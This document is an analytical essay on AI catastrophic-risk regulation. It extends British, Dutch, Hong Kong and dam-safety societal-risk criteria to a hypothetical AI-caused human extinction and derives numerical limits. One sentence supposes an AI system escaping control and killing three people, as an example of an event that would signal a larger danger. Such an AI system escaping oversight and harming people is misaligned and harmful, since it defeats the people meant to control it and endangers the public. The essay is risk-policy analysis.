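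Using 1.4 as the slope of a limit line therefore takes the number from a different use. The step is fairly natural, because if a regulator caps f × N^1.4 for a single accident, the permitted frequency falls in proportion to 1/N^1.4. But HSE kept the slope of its limit line at 1. It also told inspectors to prefer expected deaths to the risk integral, because recent research had questioned this kind of explicit weighting. The figure of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ shows how sensitive the answer is to the slope, but it is not an HSE limit.

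On HSE's preferred measure, its note sets the upper boundary for a whole site at 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years, which is 0.075 expected deaths a year. A site would reach that total if its curve followed the line F = 0.01/N from one death to 1,000 and it had no accidents that killed more. If extinction were the only possible accident, a limit of 0.075 would allow it a yearly probability of 9 × 10⁻¹², which is 7.5 times the figure from the line.

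### From one site to the whole world

HSE's arithmetic thus seems to have stopped at 1,000 deaths, and the graph by Stanley and colleagues also ends there. Extinction would kill 8.3 million times as many people. For accidents that kill up to 1,000 people, the choice of slope hardly matters. At 1,000 deaths, the limits for slopes of 1 and 1.4 differ by a factor of about three, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of such accidents. For extinction, they differ by a factor of about 1,900. Raising the slope by just 0.1 makes the extinction limit between six and seven times stricter, and experience with chemical plants could not determine the slope that precisely.

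HSE wrote that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as floods from a burst dam or crushes in sports stadiums. The death tolls of such disasters fall within the range of the Canvey graph, so HSE must have been worried about differences in the kind of risk, not the number of deaths. For example, people choose to go to a stadium, and a dam may protect the valley it endangers. An AI system differs from a gas terminal in more ways than a dam does, so the criterion may be even less valid for AI.

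HSE also admitted that it had no agreed way to weigh some features that make a disaster worse. Its examples include a child's death compared with an older person's, and the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly. The limit for 50 deaths leaves these out. That may be a small omission for a chemical fire, but irreversible harm to future generations is a large part of what makes extinction bad.

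The rule applies to one "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company runs on one site, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. This makes sense when each site threatens only its own neighbours, because if a hundred terminals just meet the limit, each community still bears only one tolerable risk. Every AI system capable of causing extinction would threaten the same 8.3 billion people, so a hundred systems at the limit would expose everyone to a hundred times the tolerable risk. A regulator would have to set one limit for all such systems together and then divide it among them.

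HSE faced a milder form of this problem with nuclear power. In the 1992 document hosted by ONR, it noted that the risk from a whole family of reactors matters, as well as the risk from each plant. In 1988 it had judged one considerable accident in 10,000 years to be just tolerable for an entire programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it had stopped trying to say how many reactors that would allow, partly because nobody knew the risks of future designs, and settled for a limit on each plant. The transport committee calculated a national figure by scaling up Canvey's risk per tonne of cargo to the country's total trade, but could not decide whether a risk above that figure would be intolerable or merely deserve close study.

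It also matters whether a hazard already exists or is only proposed. Ministers were judging tanks that had stood on Canvey for years, and removing them would have been expensive. HSE uses stricter tests when a developer wants to build houses near a chemical plant, because refusing permission costs little compared with altering an existing site. Stanley and colleagues follow the same logic and suggest targets ten times stricter for new sites than for old ones. An unreleased AI system is closer to the proposed houses, at least if society would lose little by forgoing it. Its developer would probably argue that society would lose a great deal.

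Even in Britain, the limit is less strict than the word "intolerable" suggests. HSE later estimated that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. In the note for inspectors, HSE called such risks "uncomfortably high". Stanley and colleagues think it probably chose the milder label because its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Canvey still has two sites in the highest class of chemical hazard, according to Castle Point Borough Council's *Major industrial accidents*.

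### "However small the likelihood"

A sloping line permits some probability of any accident, no matter how many people it kills, unless the regulator ends the line at a maximum number of deaths, which HSE did not do. Yet in paragraph 120 of its 2001 document, HSE describes some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", which seems to mean that no probability of them is acceptable. If any consequence is that extreme, extinction is. Treating HSE's remark as a rule would lower the limit for extinction from 1.2 × 10⁻¹² to zero.

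The context makes this reading doubtful. HSE was explaining why cost-benefit analysis should not be the sole criterion, and reporting what it believed about public attitudes. It did not name any consequence that was too extreme or give a test for recognising one. Elsewhere in the document, it leaves the decision whether to allow an activity at all to "the political and democratic system".

HSE's examples of banned activities do not support zero tolerance either. Besides 2-naphthylamine, they include pottery glazes that released too much lead. Neither could have killed a large population at once, and both had more than a tiny probability of doing harm. HSE's example of a ban based on societal concerns is the rule against employing people under 18 in lead smelting and battery manufacture, where exposure could be high. HSE said very few such bans existed.

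Where the possible consequences are much worse, British regulators have mostly chosen strict control. They license nuclear reactors. HSE gives genetically modified organisms as an example of a hazard where severity matters more than probability in its decisions, and the law allows work with them under containment rules. Strong public feeling about a small risk can also lead to strict control. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical death rate was low.

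None of these cases comes close to extinction, so they cannot show that society would tolerate even a small chance of it. They do show that HSE had not turned its general remark about extreme consequences into a working rule. A parliament could act consistently with paragraph 120 by banning a type of AI system because of a one in a trillion chance of extinction or, if the public did not regard the danger as too extreme to accept, by licensing it.

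Zero tolerance is also hard to apply in practice, because someone can imagine how almost any new technology could lead to disaster. HSE's approach to precaution partly addresses this, because it would exclude catastrophes that are merely conceivable. HSE invokes the precautionary principle only when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, and when the uncertainty is too great to evaluate the possible outcomes with confidence. Good reason can mean that the hazard resembles something already known to be dangerous, or that a sound theory, peer-reviewed where necessary, explains how the harm would come about.

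HSE took a similar view of natural disasters in the 1992 document that ONR hosts. It thought it unreasonable to require proof that a nuclear plant could survive every imaginable event, such as the impact of a large meteorite, and preferred to require generous margins of strength. This was partly because such an event would cause widespread danger with or without the plant. That reason does not apply to an AI developer whose own system would cause the extinction.

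If a theory of how an AI system could cause extinction did meet HSE's test, the F-N line would be of little use, because precaution is for cases where nobody can estimate the likelihood with confidence. HSE would then want regulators to do as they do with suspected carcinogens, working from credible scenarios, up to the worst possible case if necessary, and looking for controls that would cope with them. Regulators would still consider cost, because the United Nations definition that HSE quotes refers to "cost effective measures". But if they found no controls they trusted to work in practice, HSE's policy would be to consider a ban, whatever frequency the F-N line allowed.

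## The Dutch limit and its extra weight on large accidents

The Dutch limit line for hazardous sites has a slope of 2:

F = 10⁻³/N² a year

Under the Dutch limit, an accident that kills ten or more people near a site should happen at most once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. Extending this line to human extinction gives a limit more than 80 billion times lower than the British one.

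The line began as a rule for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. The Dutch government later applied it to every site under the EU's Seveso Directive on major accident hazards, according to *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, 2010). In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) objects to uniform limits on societal risk. Jongejan sees a common limit on individual risk as a matter of fairness, because it gives everybody the same minimum protection, but thinks limits on societal risk are a matter of efficiency and should differ where the cost of reducing risk differs greatly. By that reasoning, it was already doubtful that a limit designed for filling stations suited large chemical works, and it suits AI developers much less.

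### An obligation to explain

Dutch law lets an authority approve a site that exceeds the F-N line. The External Safety Decree (*Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen*), published in the Staatsblad in 2004, set a binding limit only for individual risk. An authority could not permit new homes, schools or hospitals where a person's yearly risk of death from the site was above one in a million.

For societal risk, the decree required the authority to give reasons for its decision. The authority had to compare the site's risk with the three frequencies for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, and describe how many people were nearby, what could reduce the risk, how rescuers would respond and whether residents could get themselves to safety. TU Delft adds that an authority must justify its decision even when a site stays below the line.

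The line is officially called the "orientation value". In 1993 a minister defined it as something for authorities to weigh when deciding whether a development is acceptable, with the ultimate aim of preventing social disruption. This history comes from Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), the rule the province of South Holland now uses to judge permits.

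The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, moved national policy away from F-N curves. An official evaluation had found that the curves did not match how administrators and residents thought about danger, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials. The Act introduced "attention areas", zones around a site within which a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die, and the limit on individual risk remains.

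Some authorities have also kept the line. If a site in South Holland exceeds it, the province repeats the calculation without the workers at neighbouring hazardous sites, then with extra safety measures and the least risky design. If the risk is still above the line, the province decides whether to accept it. A municipal rule in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the gazette for Dutch local government, also defines the orientation value as the reference for calculated societal risk.

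An AI regulator that copied the Dutch rules would therefore have to give reasons, and could approve an AI system above the line if the reasons were good enough. Attention areas would be even less useful against extinction. In the 2020 briefing, the edge of an area depends on the furthest-reaching accident that is more likely than once in a billion years, though officials were still discussing whether to change that to once in 100 million. Rarer accidents have no effect on the map. An extinction risk of one in a billion a year would mean 8.3 expected deaths a year, about 70 trillion times what the old line allows.

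### Extending the line to 8.3 billion deaths

For the death of everyone alive, the Dutch line gives

F = 0.001 / (8,300,000,000)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year

or once in about 70 billion trillion years, some five trillion times the age of the universe. The next table shows how the permitted expected deaths shrink along the way. Its last column is the weight that the line implicitly puts on each death, compared with a death in an accident that kills ten.

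| Deaths (N) | Permitted frequency per year | Expected deaths per year | Implied weight per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 8.3 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 830 million |

A regulator might well defend a weight of 10 or even 100, but 830 million is much harder to defend. Nobody chose that weight. It results from extending a straight line to 8.3 million times the distance that the decree covers.

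The Dutch line is already strict by British standards for the accident sizes that officials designed it to cover. HSE's line allows accidents that kill ten or more people 100 times as often as the Dutch line does, and accidents that kill 1,000 or more 10,000 times as often. DEGAS, the Dutch government's advisers on aviation safety, similarly complained in *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011) that Dutch policy on societal risk was several orders of magnitude more averse to risk than England's. It also objected that the Dutch norm took no account of how useful an activity was. An authority may weigh usefulness when it decides on a permit, but the line is the same for every activity.

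### A limit for the whole country

A limit on each plant does not restrict the number of plants. In 1985, the Dutch Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences (TAW) proposed judging societal risk mainly at national level, because many developments that seem harmless locally could add up to something the country would not accept. Vrijling and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s. TU Delft gives the resulting criterion as

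E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β

Here E is the expected number of deaths per year, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of deaths varies from year to year. The factor k, normally 3, sets how much weight that variation gets. The policy factor β is larger for risks that people choose or benefit from.

The standard deviation term gives large accidents extra weight. An activity with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing one person and another with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 100 both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. With k at 3, the left-hand side is 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second, so the activity with the rarer, larger accident uses about ten times as much of the national allowance.

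For a single event with yearly probability p that kills N people, the expected deaths are p × N. The standard deviation is N × √(p(1 − p)), which is very close to N√p when p is small. For extinction, the criterion becomes

pN + 3N√p ≤ 100β

The first term is negligible here, because p is far smaller than its own square root. Dropping it and solving for p gives

p ≤ (100β / 3N)²

With β at 1 and N at 8.3 billion, the limit is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ a year. If the criterion capped only expected deaths at 100, without the standard deviation, the limit would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Including the standard deviation therefore makes the extinction limit about 750 million times stricter.

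The solution has the same form as a limit line of slope 2, with N squared in the denominator. This provides a derivation for the Dutch slope, which the decree gives without one. Measuring aversion by the standard deviation leads to slope 2 for rare accidents, whatever the value of k.

The extinction limit also varies with the square of the factor β, so a tenfold change in β changes the limit a hundredfold. TU Delft bases its values on accident statistics, assuming that the risks people live with are roughly the ones they accept. The right-hand column of the next table scales the allowance up from the Dutch population, which TU Delft puts at 17 million, to the world's.

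| β | TU Delft's example | Extinction limit, Dutch allowance | Extinction limit, allowance scaled to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Mountain climbing | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | Riding a motorcycle | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | Driving a car | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | Living behind a dike | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | Living near a factory or LPG station | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

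Most people an AI system could kill have no say in its release, which suggests a β of 0.1 or lower. TU Delft uses 0.1 where people are exposed involuntarily but get some benefit, and 0.01 where they get none. A developer would point to the benefits and ask for a higher value. If the regulator agreed to raise β from 0.01 to 1, the extinction limit would be 10,000 times higher for the same system.

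The choice of β is unsettled even for a hazard as familiar as Dutch flooding. Engineers have proposed values from 0.1 to 1, according to *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter on the flood standards the government put forward in 2014. Existing flood risk exceeded even the limit for β = 1. Stricter standards for individual dikes would bring it below that limit, and planners proposed tightening the standards further in six areas where societal risk was especially high.

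Scaling the allowance to the world's population makes it 488 times larger, and because the criterion squares the allowance, every limit rises by a factor of about 240,000. There is a good argument for scaling, since an allowance of 100 deaths for 17 million people can hardly also be right for 8.3 billion. The limit for human extinction then equals the limit the original criterion sets for the death of the entire Dutch population, so aversion depends on the share of a society that dies.

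But scaling makes the rule very lax for smaller disasters. With β at 1, the worldwide allowance would be about 49,000 deaths a year, so an AI system that killed 1,000 people every year would pass. The scaled criterion is defensible for events that threaten everyone, but a regulator would need a separate limit for accidents that devastate a single town.

### One allowance and many developers

The national criterion also shows where a limit for a single site could come from. Suppose a country has M similar sites that fail independently, each with a yearly probability p of killing N people. Their variances add up, so the standard deviation for the country is N√(Mp). Putting this into the criterion, and again ignoring the small first term, gives

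p ≤ (100β / k)² / (M × N²)

With M sites, each gets 1/M of the national limit. For 1,000 sites, β = 0.03 and k = 3, the limit per site is 0.001/N², which is exactly the Dutch line. The line began with LPG stations, so this derivation may be a reconstruction after the fact, but it lets us interpret the line as one-thousandth of a national limit of 1/N².

For extinction, that national limit would be 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ a year. Dividing it by 1,000 gives the limit for one site, 1.5 × 10⁻²³, but the divisor has nothing to do with AI. If five developers in the world could cause extinction, splitting the same total equally would allow each of them 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ a year, 200 times the limit for a Dutch site.

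Dividing a total in this way keeps it fixed, whereas a limit per developer, like HSE's limit per site, lets the total rise with each new developer. A company could also double its allowance by splitting in two. If each developer were allowed a one in a million yearly risk of extinction, twenty of them could all comply and still create a total yearly risk of about one in 50,000.

The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) describes this pattern for environmental risks in general. Many people or organisations each believe they can reasonably take a risk, while the combined risk grows to "intolerable proportions". Nobody has broken a rule, so only someone responsible for the total can prevent this build-up.

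Adding up the developers' risks assumes that their failures are separate. That assumption can fail for Dutch dikes, because one storm can breach many of them. In the 1953 flood, dikes breached in about 140 places across some ten of today's dike rings (areas enclosed by dikes and high ground). Jonkman and colleagues warn that such simultaneous floods can significantly increase the national risk, since the deaths from one storm add up.

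For extinction, shared causes have the opposite effect. The number of deaths cannot rise above 8.3 billion, so the total risk depends only on the chance that at least one system causes the disaster. If ten developers' systems share a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal in all of them and is otherwise fatal in none, the total risk is one in a million. With separate causes, it would be about one in 100,000. Dividing the total equally is therefore cautious, because the real total cannot exceed the sum of the shares.

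That holds only if every route to extinction appears in somebody's estimate. A disaster might come from two systems interacting, or from a race in which each developer cuts its testing because the others have. Each developer could then report a low risk for its own system and leave out the joint risk. A regulator could reserve part of the total for joint risks before dividing the rest.

Equal shares may also be wasteful. On Jongejan's reasoning, a regulator would set each developer's limit according to what it would cost that developer to reduce its risk, which would minimise the overall cost of staying within the total. But this could give the largest share to the developer whose system is hardest to control, and other developers would have less reason to look for cheap safety measures.

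### Arguments for counting large accidents more heavily

The simplest defence of the Dutch slope is that the public dreads large accidents. Jonkman and colleagues cite psychological research in which dread helps explain how risky people think a hazard is. They add that one accident with many deaths can shock a nation, while a vast number of small ones can pass almost unnoticed.

DEGAS gives a reason that depends less on feelings. Individual risk already fully describes each resident's chance of dying, so a measure of societal risk is useful only if it captures something else, the damage to society as a whole. A disaster can wreck infrastructure, overwhelm the emergency services and leave a community unable to function for years. Ten separate accidents with 100 deaths each would give rescuers and hospitals time to recover in between. However, some of this damage is easy to count twice, since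 a careful estimate of N already includes victims who die because the hospitals are full.

Jongejan's thesis also argues on economic grounds that expected loss is a reasonable measure of a risk when people can insure fully against it at a fair price. When they cannot, they also bear the uncertainty, which typically makes the risk cost them more than the expected loss. Large floods are hard to insure because so many claims arrive together. The same reasoning supports counting any concentrated disaster at more than its expected deaths, and the standard deviation in the national criterion is one way to do this.

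Dutch governments have not applied this thinking consistently. Jongejan points out that the industrial limits give extra weight to large accidents, whereas the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally. Jonkman and colleagues calculated the constant C at which each dike ring would just meet a limit line of slope 2. For South Holland, C was 103, about 100,000 times the constant for a chemical plant.

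Part of the difference may be that dikes are expensive and that people regard floods as more natural than explosions. Even so, it is hard to argue that the industrial line reflects a general Dutch refusal to risk many lives at once. Extending South Holland's constant to the whole of humanity would give an extinction limit of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is still only slightly above one in a billion billion, because the slope matters much more than the starting point when the line is extended that far.

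### When the line rejects the safer option

Evans and Verlander would accept that a large accident may be worse than its number of deaths suggests. Their complaint is about the way a limit line checks for it. Evans and Høj set out the test as a formula:

v = the largest value of F(N) / C(N)

where F(N) is the site's curve, C(N) is the limit line, and the largest value is over all numbers of deaths. A site passes if v is no more than 1. Choosing the site with the lowest v is a minimax rule, meaning that it looks for the option whose worst feature is least bad and ignores everything else about it.

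Here are two invented sites to compare with the Dutch line.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of accidents that kill exactly 10 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Exactly 100 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Exactly 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.00011 | 0.000002 |
| Frequency × deaths², summed | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| Highest ratio to the line (v) | 1 | 2 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

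Site A touches the line at all three points and passes. Site B has 55 times fewer expected deaths but fails, because its one possible accident is twice as frequent as the line allows.

Site B is also better on the row that multiplies frequency by the square of the deaths, which already includes an aversion to large accidents. That row counts an accident with ten times the deaths as a hundred times as bad, the same trade-off that slope 2 makes along the line. This degree of aversion therefore doesn't favor Site A, even though a disaster with 1,000 deaths is half as likely there. Site B fails the test only because the test leaves out the many smaller accidents at Site A.

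Evans and Verlander propose deciding how bad an accident of each size would be, and then minimising the average harm. A regulator could still give large accidents any amount of extra weight, but would add up the harm from all possible accidents. For an AI system that could cause lesser disasters as well as extinction, a limit on this sum is stricter than an F-N line, because every smaller accident counts towards the total and leaves less room for the risk of extinction.

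Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths can adequately represent an accident's impact on society, because much of that impact depends on what the accident signals about the future. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people already understand trains, while a minor accident in an unfamiliar technology can have enormous effects if it suggests that worse accidents are likely. The standard example is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but transformed the American nuclear industry.

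This criticism applies especially to AI. If an AI system escaped control and killed three people, an F-N curve would record the event only as three deaths. It would rightly alarm the world far more than a bus crash that killed 30, because it would be evidence about a much larger danger.

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found a conflict between disliking large accidents and wanting to share risk fairly. Suppose the choice is between a hazard that will certainly kill one particular person and a hazard that gives each of two people an independent 50 per cent chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Sharing the risk seems fairer, but it creates a 25 per cent chance that both people die and a 25 per cent chance that neither does. Anyone who prefers it accepts a chance of the larger accident for the sake of fairness. Keeney showed that a consistent preference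 for equal risks implies a willingness to gamble on the number of deaths, which is the opposite of the aversion to large accidents built into slope 2.

### What people say they prefer

If the extra weight reflects public attitudes, surveys should detect it. In *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, a master's thesis at Delft, Prevaes (2023) asked respondents to make a series of choices, some about floods and some about uncertain outcomes in general. Prevaes then fitted several models to the answers, each with one function for how strongly people feel about outcomes of different sizes and another for how they perceive probabilities.

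A modified version of prospect theory, a psychological model of how people choose under risk, fitted the responses best. Respondents felt flood losses about 1.5 times as strongly as equal gains. They also showed diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further increase in a loss mattered less to them, whereas slope 2 assumes that each further death matters more. The result does not support the slope, although the comparison is inexact because the model describes how people feel about outcomes in general and the Dutch line concerns only deaths.

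The respondents were instead averse to flood risk because they treated probabilities below about 0.3 as larger than they were. Prevaes tested the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 separately and found that people perceived all chances below 1 in 100 as largely the same, and apparently could not tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

Prevaes used these results to recalculate the standards for all Dutch dike sections along rivers and coasts. The calculation also raised the value of preventing a fatality from the earlier Dutch estimate of about €6.7 million to €11.8 million, though much of that increase was inflation. The optimal flood probabilities generally became about ten times lower, and risk aversion added costs of €37 a year for each resident. People's distorted view of small probabilities influenced this outcome more than any other part of the model.

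A regulator could respond to such findings by respecting people's wishes and paying for the extra safety, or by treating the distortion as an error and setting limits by the real probabilities. Jongejan, who judges policy by its outcomes, would presumably lean towards correcting the error. The thesis lists the step from individual choices to group decisions as one of its limitations.

Neither response would produce an extinction limit. People who perceive 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as the same cannot have a meaningful preference between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²³. Surveys might show that the public wants extinction to be extremely unlikely, or wants the danger banned, but the numerical limit would have to come from elsewhere.

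### From a hundred deaths to everyone

Most of the reasons for giving large accidents extra weight concern their effects on survivors. Grief, lost trust and the closure of an industry add to the harm of the deaths themselves, and plausibly grow faster than the number of deaths. Like the societal concerns in HSE's framework, these effects occur only if people survive, so for extinction the only one left to count is the dread people feel beforehand. That dread depends on how much they think about the danger, so it could be far out of proportion to the risk, in either direction.

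The difficulty of recovering from large losses is a better reason for the extra weight. A society can usually rebuild after losing 1,000 people, may struggle after losing a tenth of its population, and cannot rebuild after losing everyone. But this implies a threshold somewhere near the end of the scale, and a line of slope 2 has none. The line gives each death ten times as much weight in an accident that kills 1,000 people as in one that kills 100, though recovery from either is hardly in doubt. It gives each death almost the same weight whether a disaster leaves a few million survivors or none.

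The argument from insurance also weakens. Insurance lets survivors share a loss, but extinction leaves nobody to pay or to compensate. Insurance therefore seems irrelevant to extinction, and the fact that the loss is uninsurable doesn't seem to justify giving it unlimited extra weight.

Keeney's point about fairness conflicts with many people's preferences when everyone could die. The certain death of half of humanity and a 50 per cent chance that everybody dies have the same expected deaths. The second option is perfectly fair, because everyone faces the same risk and shares the same fate. Yet many people would choose the first, because it leaves four billion people alive to carry on. This aversion to the largest possible accident comes from valuing humanity's survival in itself, including the generations that would follow, and has little to do with the shock or disruption that motivated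 the Dutch line.

A regulator could separate these two concerns. It might keep slope 2 up to 1,000 deaths, where the Dutch decree has figures and the arguments about disruption apply, and continue from there with slope 1, so that each further death counts equally. The extinction limit would then be

10⁻⁹ × 1,000 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year

which is 8.3 million times higher than the limit from the unbroken Dutch line. The regulator could then divide this by an explicit factor for the loss of humanity's future. A factor of 100 would give 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. To get back to the original 1.5 × 10⁻²³, it would have to argue that the lost future is 8.3 million times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Some philosophers would defend a figure of that size, but it would need their arguments, and a slope that officials first drew for filling stations cannot supply them.

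## Limit lines with cut-offs: Hong Kong and dam safety

The British and Dutch limit lines have no end, so both can be extended to 8.3 billion deaths. Other regulators' lines have cut-offs, which TU Delft divides into vertical and horizontal ones. Hong Kong has a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, beyond which no frequency is low enough to be allowed. The main US dam agency has a horizontal cut-off at one in a million a year, where the limit stops falling however many people might die. Extinction would kill far more people than the number at which either cut-off takes effect, so a vertical cut-off seems to rule out any risk of it, while a horizontal one permits a vastly higher risk than HSE's line does.

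### Hong Kong's ceiling

Hong Kong has nearly 7,000 people per square kilometre of land, and its gas terminals, chlorine stores and explosives depots compete with housing for space. The government set a limit of 1,000 deaths in its interim guidelines of 1990 and kept it in the current guidelines, which date from 1993. Hung and Lee (2020), in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, explain that the limit is meant to stop companies from building hazardous installations near crowded areas, and developers from building homes near the installations.

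The Hong Kong Planning Department describes the ceiling as a vertical line at 1,000 deaths "extending down to a frequency of 1 in a billion years". Hung and Lee, who work for the city's environment department, call anything rarer "effectively non-credible". An installation may pass even if an accident that rare could kill more than 1,000 people.

Hong Kong officials have reduced the risk largely by separating people from hazards. In 1987, about 83,000 people lived or worked where an installation exposed them to a yearly risk of death above one in 100,000, the city's limit for individuals. By 2000 nobody did, after the government moved oil and explosives depots away from the city and fitted water treatment works with equipment to contain and absorb leaking chlorine. If an existing site fails the guidelines, a government committee looks for ways to reduce the risk, so the site is not automatically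 closed. An AI developer could use something like the containment equipment, but it could not move the population out of range.

### What a limit of zero would mean

If the ceiling had no lower end, the extinction limit would be zero. A developer would have to prove that its system could not possibly kill everyone, and no evidence can prove that about any activity. To permit anything, a regulator would need a rule for deciding which dangers to ignore, and that rule would become the real limit.

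Hong Kong's courts considered such a rule when the Airport Authority planned a fuel depot beside a steel mill. Each tank would hold 35,000 cubic metres of aviation fuel. If one suddenly lost all of it, the fuel might surge over the surrounding wall and reach the hot steel. The authority's consultants went through the known causes of such a failure, including overfilling, corrosion and subsidence, and found reasons to dismiss each. They then calculated the risk only for the loss of a tenth of a tank, and the Director of Environmental Protection approved their report.

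The mill's owner sued, and in *Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection* (2006), the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal ruled that the consultants should have quantified the risk of the total loss as well. The guidelines treat 1,000 deaths as unacceptable even at one in a billion a year, so an assessor cannot leave out a deadly accident merely because nobody expects it. The court also objected that the director's lawyer had confused the accident with its causes. Tanks elsewhere had failed for reasons that nobody foresaw, so a tank could still fail from an unknown cause after the known ones had been ruled out.

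The published estimates support the court. They range from one in 5 million to one in 100,000 for the chance of a sudden total loss per tank per year. These figures are for fuel tanks in general, and a well-designed tank may do better, but even the lowest is 200 times the frequency below which Hong Kong lets assessors ignore an accident. The authority then commissioned a new assessment, which again found the risk acceptable, according to the South China Morning Post's *Consultant insists risk from aviation fuel tanks acceptable*. The government issued a new permit in May 2007 (*Fuel facility environment permit granted*, 2007).

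An AI developer that lists the known routes to extinction and dismisses them one by one makes the same mistake as the consultants. The court told assessors to start with accidents at similar sites and adjust their frequencies for the new design. This is hard to do for AI, because no AI system has caused an extinction and there is no frequency to adjust. The lawyers in the case agreed that assessors could ignore fanciful dangers, such as an attack by Martians. A developer would probably try to put extinction in that category, and the judgment gives little guidance on a danger that is unprecedented but not absurd.

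Since the ruling, assessors have had to consider every accident more frequent than one in a billion a year but may drop rarer ones. A developer could exploit this by dividing extinction into 1,000 narrow scenarios, each with a yearly chance of one in 2 billion, and dropping them all, although their combined chance is one in 2 million a year. Hung and Lee write that assessors must therefore also check the combined frequency of the events they drop.

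In practice, Hong Kong's extinction limit is one in a billion a year, or 8.3 expected deaths, which is 830 times higher than the limit from HSE's line. At 1,000 deaths, Hong Kong's ceiling is 10,000 times stricter than HSE's line, though no stricter than the Dutch one. In a briefing note on the depot, the director called the ceiling "the most stringent risk guideline in the world". But HSE's line keeps falling as the number of deaths rises, and beyond 10 million deaths it is below one in a billion, so Hong Kong's rule is more lenient than HSE's for accidents of that size.

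### The floor under dam safety

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), which publishes guidelines for dam engineers, had a 1994 limit curve that grew steeper as the number of deaths rose. ANCOLD (1998) explained that it had borrowed the curve from a nuclear industry proposal that no other jurisdiction was known to have adopted. In the same position paper, its working group switched to a line of slope 1 and added a floor at one in a million a year. For new dams and major enlargements, it set a stricter target with a floor at one in 10 million.

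The group saw little point in a steeper slope once the line had a floor, because the slope would then matter only for fairly small accidents. For extinction, slopes 1 and 2 would both give the same limit, one in a million.

In the western United States, the Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could endanger people. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set a threshold of one in 10,000 for the yearly probability of a dam failure that would kill up to ten people. The threshold then falls with a slope of 1 (tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths) until it reaches one in a million at 1,000 deaths, and stays there for higher death tolls.

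The US Army Corps of Engineers, the other large federal dam owner, also sets a limit of one in 10,000 for the people most at risk from its levees (USACE 2019). It judges larger losses against a separate societal line and allows exceptions where further risk reduction is not justified or feasible. The Bureau of Reclamation says its basic thresholds match those of the other federal dam agencies.

The next table applies the dam guidelines to extinction, including those of New South Wales, which replace the lowest part of the limit line with a review.

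| Guideline | Lower end of the line | Expected deaths per year if applied to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1998 | Floor at 1 in a million | 8,300 |
| Australia, 1998, target for new dams | Floor at 1 in 10 million | 830 |
| Australia, 2003 (since superseded) | Floor at 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 |
| New South Wales, 2006 | Review below 1 in a million and above 1,000 deaths | No figure |
| Bureau of Reclamation, 2011 | Review below 1 in a million and above 1,000 deaths | No figure |
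| Bureau of Reclamation, 2022 | Floor at 1 in a million | 8,300 |

A floor at one in a million allows an extinction risk 830,000 times higher than HSE's line does. The bureau would not accept this as its view of extinction, since it says its guidelines are specific to its own dams and make no broader claim about how much risk society should accept. The case for repairs is stronger when a dam's risk is above the threshold, but the bureau can still decide not to repair it.

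### Why engineers wanted a floor

ANCOLD's main reason for the floor was that dam engineers' knowledge is limited. Soil, rock and building materials vary, and the working group doubted that anyone could build a dam with a probability of failure below the floor at a practicable cost, or at least that anyone could reliably assess such a low probability. Dams had historically failed about once in 10,000 years of operation, a rate a hundred times higher than the floor. The Bureau of Reclamation's record was similar. The collapse of its Teton Dam in 1976 was its first failure in about 10,300 dam-years.

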